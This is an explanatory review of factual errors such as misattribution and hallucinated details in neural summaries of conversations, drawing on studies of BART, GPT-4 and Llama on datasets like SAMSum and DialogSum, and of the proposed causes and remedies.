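# Factual errors in abstractive dialogue summaries, and whether conditioning on entities, entity chains or sketches reduces them

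## What makes a summary of a conversation unfaithful?

Dialogue summarization turns a conversation, such as a chat between friends, a business meeting, a customer service call or a doctor's visit, into a short text that gives its main points to someone who was not there. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, define the input as a chronological sequence of turns, D = {U₁, …, U_T}, where each turn pairs a speaker with what that speaker said. The output is a summary from a third party's point of view. Neural networks now write such summaries fluently, but some of their sentences report things nobody said or credit the right act to the wrong person. A summary with such a sentence is unfaithful because it makes a claim that the conversation does not support.

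A short chat from SAMSum, a collection of messenger conversations that Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SAMSum Corpus*, shows the problem. Hannah asks Amanda for Betty's number. Amanda looks, cannot find it, and tells Hannah to ask Larry, because "He called her last time we were at the park together". Hannah hardly knows Larry and would rather have Amanda text him. "Just text him", Amanda answers, and Hannah reluctantly agrees. The human-written summary records that Hannah needs the number and Amanda doesn't have it, and ends with "She needs to contact Larry."

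Liu and Chen (2021), in *Controllable Neural Dialogue Summarization with Personal Named Entity Planning*, show one neural model's summary of this chat. It includes "she texted Larry last time at the park", where "she" is Amanda, but Larry had actually called Betty. The sentence still scores well on measures that count shared words, because nearly all of its words would also appear in a correct summary.

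### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summarizer selects sentences from the source, while an abstractive summarizer writes new ones. *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2021) describes extractive methods as more accurate and faithful, and abstractive methods as more concise and fluent. Copying works tolerably well for news because reporters put the most important information at the top. Chats have no such opening paragraph, and their speakers talk in the first person, answer questions several turns late and change their minds.

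Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022), in *He Said, She Said*, ran an extractive model on Hannah's chat. It selected Hannah's opening question and Amanda's remarks that "he" called "her" at the park and that "he's very nice". These lines are all copied from the chat, but they don't tell the reader who "he" is.

The same researchers measured how well a summary could score if it only copied turns from the conversation. An oracle, a procedure with access to the human summary, picked the turns that matched it best and scored 45.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with the human summary. A fine-tuned abstractive model scored 52.9 without that access. When a model first rewrote every turn in the third person, with names in place of pronouns, the oracle's score rose to 50.6. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from how the turns were phrased, though ROUGE-1 measures wording and not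 faithfulness.

Meetings are even harder to summarize by copying because many participants contribute fragments of one decision. According to Feng and colleagues, this scattering of information is why researchers moved to abstractive methods.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. To make "He called her" clear to someone who hasn't read the conversation, a summarizer has to replace both pronouns with names, and it can choose the wrong ones.

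### How a model writes a summary

Researchers usually summarize dialogue with an encoder-decoder model, also known as a sequence-to-sequence model. *CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), a review of 133 papers on dialogue summarization, found that the field relies heavily on one such model, BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019).

The chat enters the model as one long string, with the speaker's name before each turn. Software splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the tokens on both sides. So the vector for "he" can carry information from "Ask Larry" one turn earlier.

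The decoder then produces the summary from left to right. At each step it combines the tokens it has already written with the encoder's vectors, which it weights by their relevance to the next token (cross-attention). The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole summary y, given the dialogue D, is the product of these steps:

p(y | D) = p(y₁ | D) × p(y₂ | y₁, D) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, D)

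If the decoder has produced "Amanda tells Hannah to ask", a good model gives "Larry" a high probability and "Betty" a low one. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial summaries, extends each, and returns the most probable one. Both stop at a special end token, and neither checks a finished clause against the chat. If the decoder has started a clause with "she", the next token has to continue from "she", even if the correct subject was Larry.

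BART acquires its abilities in two stages. In pre-training, Lewis and colleagues damaged ordinary text and trained the model to restore it. For the large version they used 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages, hid 30% of the tokens and shuffled the sentences. Fine-tuning then continues on pairs of a dialogue and a human-written reference summary. It adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower the loss

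L = −Σ log p(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, D),

where rₜ is the t-th token of the reference. The loss falls as the model gives the reference's tokens higher probability. At every step of training the decoder receives the reference's own earlier tokens instead of its own guesses.

Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, point out that this loss works word by word and so does not explicitly encourage factual consistency. The reference summary of Hannah's conversation ends with "contact Larry", and the loss penalizes a low probability for "contact" as much as an equally low one for "Larry". But replacing "Larry" with "Betty" would make the sentence wrong, while replacing "contact" with "text" would not.

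Instruction-following language models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, also write token by token, but users can skip fine-tuning and leave the model's parameters unchanged. A user puts an instruction and the dialogue into the prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples. One SAMSum prompt in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) has three chats, each followed by its summary, and then a new chat to summarize.

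Zhu and colleagues say that large language models write more factually consistent summaries than smaller models do, and they used summaries from GPT-3.5 to train BART and two similar models. But large language models still make errors about who did what. In a chat from *Listen to the Layers* (2026), Lia asks whether her friends are at the canteen. Maria and Tom are already queuing to pay, and Lia replies that she will join them. A language model's summary wrongly says that all three are in the queue.

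### The datasets

Fine-tuning needs thousands of dialogues with reference summaries. For SAMSum, Gliwa and colleagues asked linguists to invent chats like the ones they write every day, then asked language experts to summarize them. The summaries had to be short, give the important information, name the speakers and use the third person. SAMSum has 16,369 chats of 3 to 30 turns, each with one reference summary, and about three quarters of the chats are between two people. The training set has 14,732 chats, the validation set 818 and the test set 819. Liu and Chen report that the training summaries average 23 words.

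Four other datasets cover different kinds of talk:

- DialogSum has 12,460 training dialogues. According to *Spoken DialogSum* (2025), they are everyday spoken conversations about such matters as work, education and healthcare, drawn from earlier collections and a website for practising English.
- MediaSum consists of 463,000 transcripts of media interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.
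- SummScreen pairs transcripts of television episodes with summaries.
- QMSum contains meetings, and each summary answers a query about one part of a meeting.

Bertsch and colleagues report that turns average 37.5 words in MediaSum's NPR interviews and 53.1 in its CNN interviews, compared with 8.4 in the SAMSum chats they worked with. Their model for rewriting turns, trained only on SAMSum, became repetitive on such long turns and handled speakers' full names badly. Zhu and colleagues likewise caution that results on short daily dialogues may not carry over to academic meetings or television interviews.

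### Faithful, true, intrinsic, extrinsic

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if the source dialogue supports every claim in it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality, which is judged against the world rather than the source. Suppose Amanda calls Larry very nice in a dialogue that never mentions Betty's home town. A summary that reports Amanda's opinion is faithful even if she is wrong about Larry, but adding Betty's home town would make it unfaithful even if the town is correct.

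The second comparison is impossible in SAMSum because linguists invented Betty. It is possible for a news interview, where an added fact may be correct and useful. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this but note that most researchers still treat such additions with caution, since they can't be verified from the source.

A statement in a summary can be supported by the conversation without quoting it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the source, as hallucination, the general term for unsupported content. For example, nobody in the chat writes "Hannah will text Larry", but Amanda's "Just text him" and Hannah's "Alright" together support it.

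The same paper divides hallucinations by where their material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the source. An example is "She texted Larry last time at the park". Texting, Larry and the park all appear in the chat, but the sentence gets the actor, the action and the recipient wrong.

Extrinsic hallucinations add information that is not in the source. Bertsch and colleagues produced one when they trained a model to rewrite single turns in the third person and gave it Hannah's first question without the rest of the chat. The model returned "Hannah asks John if he has Betty's number," although nobody in the chat is called John. The question referred to the person addressed only as "you", but the human rewrites in the training data used names in such places, so the model made one up.

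Definitions also differ on how to classify the John error. Ji and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. By that definition the John error is intrinsic, because in the chat it was Hannah who asked Amanda. Sorting errors by origin would make it extrinsic, because John isn't in the chat. This is more practical for methods that work on names. Comparing the summary's names with those in the chat catches John but misses "she texted Larry", because Larry does appear there.

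Misattribution is an intrinsic error that assigns a statement, act or property to the wrong person. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) lists wrong pronouns and swapped names among its examples of intrinsic errors. In a clear example from Gliwa and colleagues (2019), Randolph asked Maya, who was at the pharmacy, to buy him earplugs, but a model's summary had Randolph buying earplugs for Maya.

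Zhu and colleagues print seven summaries of Hannah's chat, the human-written reference among them. Three of the seven credit an act or a property to the wrong person. Here are the sentences at fault, followed by one from the reference:

| Sentence | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Amanda doesn't have Betty's number but Hannah does." | FactPegasus, a model designed for factual consistency in news summaries | Misattribution: Hannah is the one asking for the number |
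| "Amanda will text him." | BART, fine-tuned in the ordinary way | Misattribution: Hannah agreed to do it |
| "Hannah asks for Betty's number, but can't find it." | BART, trained on GPT-3.5's summaries as well | Misattribution: Amanda did the looking |
| "She needs to contact Larry." | The human-written reference | Faithful if "she" is Hannah, but the pronoun could also mean Amanda |

*Don't Believe Everything You Read* (2023) classes the claim that Amanda will text Larry as a "wrong reference", and changing "Amanda" to "Hannah" corrects it. The third sentence is harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues fault that summary only for ambiguous uses of "she", but the sentence's grammar plainly makes Hannah the one who could not find the number, so careful readers can differ over what counts as an error. The reference in the last row, which is the text models learn from, also has an unclear pronoun.

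Errors can concern times and decisions as well as people. Kirstein and colleagues give the example of two coworkers who confirm a meeting for the next day. In the summary, the meeting took place "yesterday", which is an intrinsic error about time. The summary also includes decisions that nobody made, which is an extrinsic error.

### Names, pronouns and conditioning

Attempts to prevent these errors rely on two older language technologies. Named entity recognition finds names in a text and labels them as people, places, organisations and so on. In Hannah's chat, it should label Hannah, Amanda, Betty and Larry as people. Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same person or thing. Here, "Larry", "he" and "him" belong in one group and "Betty" and "her" in another, while "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

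Both tasks matter more in conversation than in most prose, and coreference is the harder of the two. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that about 72% of mentions in conversation are anaphoric, meaning they refer to something mentioned earlier. They add that coreference software trained on ordinary text performs far worse on dialogue. Even people can't resolve some references. When Amanda recalls that "we were at the park together", for example, it is unclear from the chat whether "we" includes Hannah.

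Conditioning means making the summary depend on a signal besides the dialogue. If C is that signal, every factor in the product above changes from p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D) to p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D, C). Liu and Chen use a list of people's names as C. They join it to the dialogue with a separator token and fine-tune BART on the combined input. For Hannah's chat, the training list is Hannah, Betty, Amanda, Larry, in the order the human summary mentions them. In real use no human summary exists, so the list has to come from elsewhere. In other methods, the model writes the signal itself before writing the summary.

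A list that omits John should discourage the model from mentioning him. It is less clear whether a list can prevent the error about Larry and the phone call, because "She texted Larry last time at the park" mentions nobody outside the four names, and the list doesn't specify who called whom.

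## Which factual errors appear in dialogue summaries, and how often?

Researchers count factual errors by having people read summaries and mark what is wrong. Most older counts cover BART and similar fine-tuned models on SAMSum chats. Roughly a quarter to a half of those summaries had at least one factual error, depending on the model and who did the counting. GPT-4 made fewer errors on the same chats, but many were of a kind that BART hardly ever made.

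### Fine-tuned models

*Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (Chen and Yang, 2020) reports an early count of errors in dialogue summaries. Chen and Yang compared 100 SAMSum summaries from their model, Multi-view BART, with the human-written references. The model divides a chat into blocks by topic and again by stage, from openings to conclusions, and uses both divisions to write the summary. Of the 100 summaries, 37 lacked information that the reference had, 27 connected an action or a place with the wrong speaker ("wrong references"), 24 drew a wrong conclusion from what the speakers said, 13 included content that the reference did not mention, and 6 used the wrong gendered pronoun. A summary could have several of these faults, and 24 had none.

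Only some of these are factual errors. An omission is not a false claim, and content missing from the reference summary may still be in the chat. The 27 wrong references are the clearest failures of faithfulness. They were closely associated with chats in which people often referred to one another or used pronouns, a difficulty Chen and Yang counted in 33 of the 100 chats.

In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 150 chats from the SAMSum test set and checked five summaries of each against the chat itself. One summary was the human reference. The other four came from plain BART, Multi-view BART, Coref-BART (which receives coreference information) and CondigSum-BART (whose training emphasizes topics). Two people labelled every summary, and a third settled disagreements about whether a summary had an error.

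Between 36% and 50% of each model's summaries had at least one factual error. Plain BART had the lowest error rate. The three variants' rates were about ten percentage points higher, even though they scored better on ROUGE.

About 17% of the human references had errors too. Some were typos, which models rarely make. For SAMSum, one person wrote each reference and nobody checked it, so models learn partly from faulty summaries. Faulty references also weaken any error count that uses them as its standard. Wang and colleagues raise this objection against the error annotations published with CONFIT, a method for training more faithful dialogue summarizers, and it applies equally to Chen and Yang's figures.

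The most frequent errors in the models' summaries concerned who did something or to whom, followed by wrong details such as dates or places. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors about people to the way conversations scatter information over many turns and speakers. But a single turn can be enough to cause one. In one chat, Freddie asks his Nanna, Winnie, when she is coming to visit, and she answers that "Nanna has broken her leg". CondigSum-BART's summary says that "Winnie's Nanna" broke her leg, when it was Winnie herself.

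In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) collected a much larger sample of 4,000 summaries, using four models to summarize 500 dialogues from SAMSum and 500 from DialogSum. The models were BART, Multi-view BART, UniLM (also pre-trained) and CODS, which drafts a sketch before it writes the summary. College students marked the wrong words in each summary and corrected them.

| Model | SAMSum summaries with a factual error | DialogSum summaries with a factual error |
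|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.0% | 31.2% |
| Multi-view BART | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| CODS | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| UniLM | 51.2% | 44.8% |

Wrong entities (people or things) and wrong predicates (usually verbs) were the most common errors. Again, plain BART did best. Chen and Yang had found that their own model did better than plain BART, with 27 wrong references against 33 on the same 100 chats. But a difference of six in a hundred could easily be chance, and they were measuring agreement with the reference summaries. The two later studies are better evidence about faithfulness.

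Those two studies still report different error rates for BART on SAMSum, 26% in one and about 36% in the other. Part of the gap may come from which chats each study used, and part probably comes from the annotators, because people often disagree about whether a summary is wrong.

Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, measured how closely annotators agree on factual errors. Twelve graduate students worked in pairs on summaries from SAMSum and the meeting dataset QMSum. Before the pairs discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 on whether a sentence had any error, and from 0.25 to 0.44 on the type of error. An earlier trial with online crowd workers produced no meaningful results.

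After discussion, the pairs agreed on 1,340 sentences from 475 summaries. They found errors in 33.3% of the SAMSum sentences and 41.9% of the QMSum ones. Part of the difference arose because models fine-tuned on QMSum often copied long passages from the meeting, including pronouns that no longer had anything to refer to.

On SAMSum, BART had the lowest share of faulty sentences, 24.0%, and its errors were mostly intrinsic. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, an early large language model, had the highest share, 58.7%, and most of its errors were extrinsic.

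### GPT-4 and circumstantial inference

Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, reused the dialogues from Gao's and Wang's teams. They prompted Alpaca-13B, a small open model, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarize the dialogues without giving them any examples. Two professional fact-checkers marked every span of words that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked evidence in it, and a linguist on the team then sorted the spans by type.

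About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one such span, compared with 40% of Alpaca's, 35% of BART's and between 42% and 47% for the other fine-tuned models. Alpaca was roughly level with BART on DialogSum and worse on SAMSum. Different people labelled the fine-tuned models' summaries, so small gaps in this ranking mean little. GPT-4's lead of about 20 percentage points over the variants of BART is harder to attribute to the change of labellers. GPT-4's error rate was still far higher than the rate of under 5% that an earlier study found for GPT-3 on news articles.

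The types of error had changed more than the totals. In one chat, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. Betsy can't, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days "in the kindergarten". GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably right, but neither of them says so. Ramprasad and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, a plausible claim based on indirect evidence.

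They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Two parents have no reason to tell each other whose son Johnny is. But a summary's reader wasn't there and might want to know, so the model adds a guess. In another chat, Cameron calls Peyton "honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, although people also call their partners "honey".

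Whether a circumstantial inference is an error depends on how much a summary may infer. The usual definition of hallucination excludes anything a reader can infer from the source. The fact-checkers had similar instructions to accept logical inferences and common knowledge but mark deductions that relied on outside facts. Reasonable people will disagree about where to draw that line. Ramprasad and colleagues accept that such guesses can be useful in a summary of an ambiguous chat, but they point out that inferring from a conversation about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes would be more serious.

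Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the two language models' summaries and only 1% of those in BART's. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the language models' errors and more than half of BART's. BART's logical errors also included wrong verbs and negations. Because these percentages are shares of errors, they do not show how many of GPT-4's summaries would be error-free if circumstantial inferences were allowed.

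Errors about who is who, which Ramprasad and colleagues call referential, made up a similar share of errors for both generations of models. For BART, 95% of these were coreference errors, in which a name or pronoun points to the wrong person, and 5% were misattributions, in which the summary credits a statement or a piece of information to the wrong source. For the newer language models, 58% were misattributions. Swapping a name also gives an act to the wrong person, so BART's low share of misattributions doesn't mean it rarely made that mistake. Wang and colleagues, who classed such swaps as wrong subjects and objects, found them to be the most common error.

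BART sometimes produced nonsensical text, but GPT-4 did not. Its few remaining errors were facts from outside the conversation and jokes or sarcasm reported as literal statements.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models of several sizes and also found many errors in their summaries. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest error rate. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Two full-time annotators checked each summary for ten types of error, and the researchers broke ties.

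They illustrate the ten types with invented mistakes about one short conversation. A person asks the assistant to search for a steak and mushroom recipe. The assistant says it will look, and then quotes one that comes with roasted beets and potato salad. The person finds it "very yummy", and the assistant asks whether they are in the mood for a homemade version. Five types concern turns and speakers:

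- Wrong turn sequence: the summary swaps the last two turns, so that "yummy" becomes the answer to the assistant's question.
- Missed turn: it leaves out the assistant's last question.
- Speaker misattribution: it has the assistant find the recipe yummy.
- Speaker identity bias: it calls the person "she", though the conversation gives no clue to their gender.
- Viewpoint distortion: it states as a fact that the assistant began looking up a recipe, when the only evidence is that the assistant said so.

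The other five concern what someone said within a turn:

- Wrong linking: beets and potato salad become "roasted potato and beet salad".
- Changed meaning: the mushrooms turn into tofu.
- Extrinsic conversation: the person also asks for a side of greens.
- Extrinsic context: the summary explains that the person was probably hungry.
- Missed conversation: it drops the potato salad.

Of the 192 summaries, 135 (70.3%) had at least one hallucination error. This count excludes the two types of omission, as well as viewpoint distortion, which Ramnath and colleagues consider a matter of judgment and count separately. Hallucinations within a turn appeared in 62% of summaries, compared with 24% for hallucinations about turns and speakers. Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8%. Almost 30% of summaries missed a whole turn, and 73.4% missed some detail.

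The last of these numbers means very little, because the annotators had to mark any missing detail apart from greetings, and a summary has to leave details out. Ramnath and colleagues themselves call the label extremely harsh and unrealistic.

The hallucination labels are also strict, though less so. "Changed meaning" covers exaggeration and questions that the summary turns into statements. "Extrinsic context" covers any comment on what a speaker might have meant. Llama often ended a summary with such a comment, for instance that a remark about a playlist implied "a misunderstanding". These comments would mislead few readers about the conversation.

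Other errors that look just as small can be unfair to a speaker. In one conversation, a person asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, and the assistant suggested three. The person then explained that they meant talk shows and the like. The summary moved this requirement into the opening question, so the assistant seemed to have ignored it. Ramnath and colleagues saw many such cases.

What counts as viewpoint distortion depends even more on convention. Ramnath and colleagues want a summary to report that the person *said* they had no time, in case it isn't true. By that standard, the human reference for Hannah's chat also contains this error, because it states as fact that Amanda doesn't have Betty's number. The distinction hardly matters for a chat between friends, but it could matter a great deal in a summary of a customer's dispute with a bank, where the two sides may give different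 accounts of what happened.

Length also raises the 70.3% figure. The 192 summaries have 835 sentences, a little over four each, while SAMSum's reference summaries average 23 words. If 24% of sentences had an error, as BART's did on SAMSum in the 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues, and errors were independent, about two thirds of four-sentence summaries would have at least one. The 70.3% is therefore not evidence that Llama is less faithful than BART. Models look far better when errors are counted per fact. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, a test of 28 models by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), the conversations supported 96.4% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries.

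The choice of conversations probably lowers some of the error rates. The speakers are called only "Human" and "Assistant", and the annotators found no case of speaker identity bias. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the generic names are one reason, along with the quality of the summarizer, because this error did appear in a first look at other datasets, including SAMSum. A summarizer can guess gender from names like Hannah and Larry, and Chen and Yang found wrong gendered pronouns in 6 of their 100 summaries. Generic names may also make the speakers easier to tell apart, and there are only two of them, who take strict turns, with one asking for help and the other giving it. Keeping track of speakers is harder in a group chat about who will text whom, so the rate of speaker misattribution in these conversations is a poor guide to the rate among friends or colleagues.

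### The error types side by side

The studies classify errors differently and their labels overlap, so the table merges those that mean nearly the same thing. Several of its examples come from a conversation in *DIAL-SUMMER* about what to watch on Netflix and Peacock.

| Type of error | In the conversation | In the summary | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Fiona doesn't know what to give her dad | Jonathan doesn't know | Wang and colleagues |
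| Wrong pronoun | Fiona wonders what she should give | Fiona wonders what "he" should give | Wang and colleagues |
| Assumed identity | The person's gender is unknown | "She" liked the recipe | Ramnath and colleagues |
| Negation or reversal | Fiona's dad likes military things | He hates them | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong particulars | A birthday gift | A Christmas gift | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong predicate | Lucas called the airport | Lucas emailed it | Zhu and colleagues, 2023 |
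| Wrong link between statements | Flights are full because students are returning from holidays | Vanessa will book the 9:45 flight because students are returning | Zhu and colleagues, 2023 |
| Wrong link between items | The assistant suggests "Young Sheldon" on Netflix | It suggests "Young Sheldon" on Peacock | Ramnath and colleagues |
| Wrong order | The person mentions Peacock only after the first suggestion | The person asks for shows on Peacock from the start | Ramnath and colleagues |
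| Logical error | Jane wants to meet at 4:30 instead of 5 | Jane suggests meeting later | Ramprasad and colleagues |
| Changed meaning | "Brooklyn 99" | "Brooklyn 90" | Ramnath and colleagues |
| Claim stated as fact | The person says they don't have much time | The person did not have enough time | Ramnath and colleagues |
| Invented event | Nobody says thank you | The person thanked the assistant | Ramnath and colleagues |
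| Circumstantial inference | Greg and Betsy discuss who will pick up Johnny | Johnny is their son | Ramprasad and colleagues |
| Added explanation | The person asks for a steak recipe | The person was probably hungry | Ramnath and colleagues |
| Added world knowledge | A speaker will vote for "Biden" | The speaker will vote for Joe Biden | Ramprasad and colleagues |
| Sarcasm taken literally | Alyssa mocks Fergie's national anthem | Alyssa likes it | Ramprasad and colleagues |
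| Omission | The assistant suggests "The Office" as well | The summary does not mention it | Ramnath and colleagues |

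## Why do models invent facts or credit them to the wrong speaker?

Researchers have proposed at least seven causes, from the way models learn to errors in the transcripts. Several can affect the same summary, and some have stronger evidence than others. Experiments show that changing the speakers' names changes the summary, but researchers have mostly asserted, without testing it, that scattered information leads to misattribution.

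### The training loss

The training loss weights every token of a reference summary equally, so uncertainty about a name adds little to the total. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one half each to "Hannah" and "Amanda" as the first word of a sentence. The correct name then adds −log(½), or about 0.69, to the loss. If each word is one token, an average SAMSum summary has 22 other words, and raising their probabilities by about 3% each would offset that amount. A model can therefore get much better at wording during training while remaining uncertain about who did what.

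In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce such errors by adding two terms to the training loss. One trained the model to represent correct summaries differently from faulty versions, made for example by swapping nouns. The other trained it to recognize whether two words in a chat came from the same speaker. On 100 SAMSum chats, the share of summaries with a name or pronoun for the wrong person fell from 37% to 17% for BART and from 46% to 13% for T5, another pre-trained model. On 20 business meetings from the AMI corpus, the share fell only from 35% to 30% for BART, a difference of one meeting, and stayed at 50% for T5.

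The SAMSum results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves many avoidable errors. The results don't show that equal weighting causes them, because neither addition gives names more weight, and the researchers tested both together. A direct test would raise the weight of names and change nothing else.

To measure how much models learn about speakers from the ordinary training loss, Wang and colleagues swapped the speakers' names in correct summaries and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the correct and faulty summaries. The large version of BART gave the correct summary a higher probability in 84% of comparisons, and the smallest version of T5 did so in 70%, where guessing would give 50%. So models learn a good deal about who did what from the ordinary loss. Some of the failures may be due to wording, since the correct summaries included paraphrases produced by machine translation,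 and an awkward paraphrase can get a lower probability than a fluent sentence with the wrong name.

### Faulty reference summaries

Wang's team found factual errors in about one in six of the SAMSum reference summaries they checked. Reproducing these errors lowers a model's training loss just as reproducing correct statements does, so the model may learn to write summaries that don't always match the dialogue.

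An experiment that Wang and colleagues ran to test their scoring method supports this. They needed a series of models that were less and less faithful, so they corrupted some of the training dialogues, for example by swapping speakers' names, and left the summaries unchanged. The dialogues and summaries then no longer agreed. They trained each of four models at 21 levels of corruption, from none of the dialogues to all of them. The more corrupted dialogues a model had trained on, the less reliably it ranked correct summaries above faulty ones, with rank correlations of at least 0.997.

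This is good evidence that mismatched training examples do harm. However, the faulty summaries in the test contained the same kinds of swaps as the corrupted dialogues, and a rank correlation doesn't show how large an effect is. The harm from SAMSum's own errors, which are rarer and more varied, could be small.

References can also train a model to invent details when their writers had information that the model isn't given. This is how one rewrite of Hannah's chat came to include an invented person, John. Bertsch and colleagues report that the model that produced it, which received only one turn at a time, often invented names. They also trained a model with the whole chat as input, and annotators preferred its output 86% of the time in a blind comparison on 22 conversations. The two models' ROUGE-1 scores were almost the same, 62.6 and 63.6, so the invented names had little effect on this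 measure of shared words.

### First- and second-person pronouns

A model has to replace "I" and "you" with names when it writes a summary, which is usually easy in a chat between two people. "We" is harder because it can mean everyone in the chat, some of them, or the speaker and someone outside the chat, such as a husband.

Bertsch and colleagues tried resolving pronouns before summarizing. Annotators rewrote SAMSum chats turn by turn in the third person, so that Laura's "I need a new printer :/" became "Laura is frustrated that she needs a new printer." The team fine-tuned BART on 545 of these rewritten chats to rewrite a marked turn, given the whole chat. An extractive model then selected from BART's rewritten turns to form the summaries.

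Annotators checked these extractive summaries for 100 chats, along with summaries of the same chats from an ordinary abstractive BART model. Three of the extractive summaries contradicted the chat, compared with 18 of the abstractive ones. The totals rise to 5 and 22 when they include summaries with claims that the chat neither supported nor contradicted. The abstractive model's common errors were crediting actions to the wrong person and reversing meanings.

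The difference is large, but the extractive system both rewrote the turns and copied whole sentences instead of composing new ones. Copying alone prevents many errors because it can't combine one speaker's name with another speaker's act. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed an abstractive model that summarized the rewritten chats. Copying also lowered the ROUGE-1 score, which was 39.6 for the best extractive system and 52.9 for fine-tuned BART.

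The result may even suggest that pronouns are not the main difficulty. BART also did the rewriting, so it had to work out who the same "I" and "you" referred to, yet its rewrites led to only five faulty summaries in 100. It seems to handle pronouns fairly well one turn at a time and to make more mistakes when it condenses a whole chat into a sentence or two. But the extractive model may also have selected turns that were easy to rewrite.

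### Scattered, corrected and unstated facts

Summarizing a conversation is hard partly because a later turn can rule out what an earlier one suggested. In one SAMSum chat, someone has crashed into a red Honda just like Mike's, and Ernest is relieved to hear that it isn't Mike's car, which Mike had taken to the garage that day. Tang and colleagues found that BART's summary still had Mike parking on Ernest's street, while the summaries from T5 and Pegasus, a third pre-trained model, implied that the damaged car was Mike's. Speakers also leave things unsaid, and a model may fill the gap with a guess, for example that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son.

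Wang and colleagues did not test their view that scattered information is the leading cause of errors about people, but Ramnath and colleagues offer some indirect support for it. In their study of Llama's summaries of conversations with an AI assistant, misattributions and changed meanings were most common in the middle of the summary, and the omitted turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation. Llama may have had more trouble with the middle of a conversation than with its end. But the middle of a summary may simply have more sentences in which errors can occur.

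Tang's figures for meetings are evidence against this explanation. BART named the wrong person in 35% of its summaries of AMI meetings, which average 289 turns, and in 37% of its summaries of SAMSum chats, which average about 11. If scattered facts were the main cause, the meetings should have produced many more of these errors, especially as their reference summaries average about 320 words. But twenty meetings are too few to settle the question, and errors about things rather than people did rise, from 10% in the chats to 45% in the meetings. A better test would move the same facts closer together in a conversation and count the errors again.

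### Expectations about names

A model may associate names with things from its pre-training data that have nothing to do with the conversation. Jia, Tang and Zhu (2023), in *Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues*, tested this by changing only the speakers' names in SAMSum chats. About 74% of a fine-tuned BART model's summaries then differed in more than the names. About 70% of those, or roughly half of all the summaries, differed in content.

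With one set of names, for example, BART's summary wrongly included Betsy among the people who didn't want to go somewhere, a mistake it did not make with another set. ChatGPT's summary of a different chat left out the third speaker under one set of names but not under the other.

Because only the names changed, this is strong evidence that names affect summaries. It is weaker evidence that they cause factual errors, since two summaries can report different facts and both be faithful.

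Some names also led to better summaries than others, judged by similarity to the references. BART generally did best with common names that have no other use. It usually did worst with names that are also ordinary words or places, such as June and Florida, even compared with rare names. Among four racial and ethnic groups of names, scores were lowest for the Asian and Pacific Islander group.

Replacing every name with a label such as "Speaker1" stops the choice of names from affecting the summary, but it lowered ROUGE-2, which measures word-pair overlap with a reference summary, from 28.1 to 27.0. Jia and colleagues instead trained BART to process copies of a chat with different names in the same way. This reduced the differences between the copies' summaries by about a third and raised ROUGE-2 to 29.0.

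These experiments can't show whether models rely on expectations about gender, because the researchers replaced each name with another of the same gender. Such expectations could explain the wrong gendered pronouns that Chen and Yang found, but a model can also write "he" for a woman because it has confused her with another speaker.

### Errors in the transcript

SAMSum chats come with correct speaker labels. For a recorded meeting, software has to recognize the words and work out who spoke them, a step called diarization. If the transcript credits a remark to the wrong person, a summary can be faithful to the transcript and still be wrong about the meeting.

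*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an AMI meeting. One participant said "I can explain it", a second said "Yeah", and a third asked whether the first had annotated her code nicely. The first said she had. Google's speech recognition merged all four turns into one, and the diarization software credited everything to the second participant. A summary of this transcript would say the wrong person offered to explain the code.

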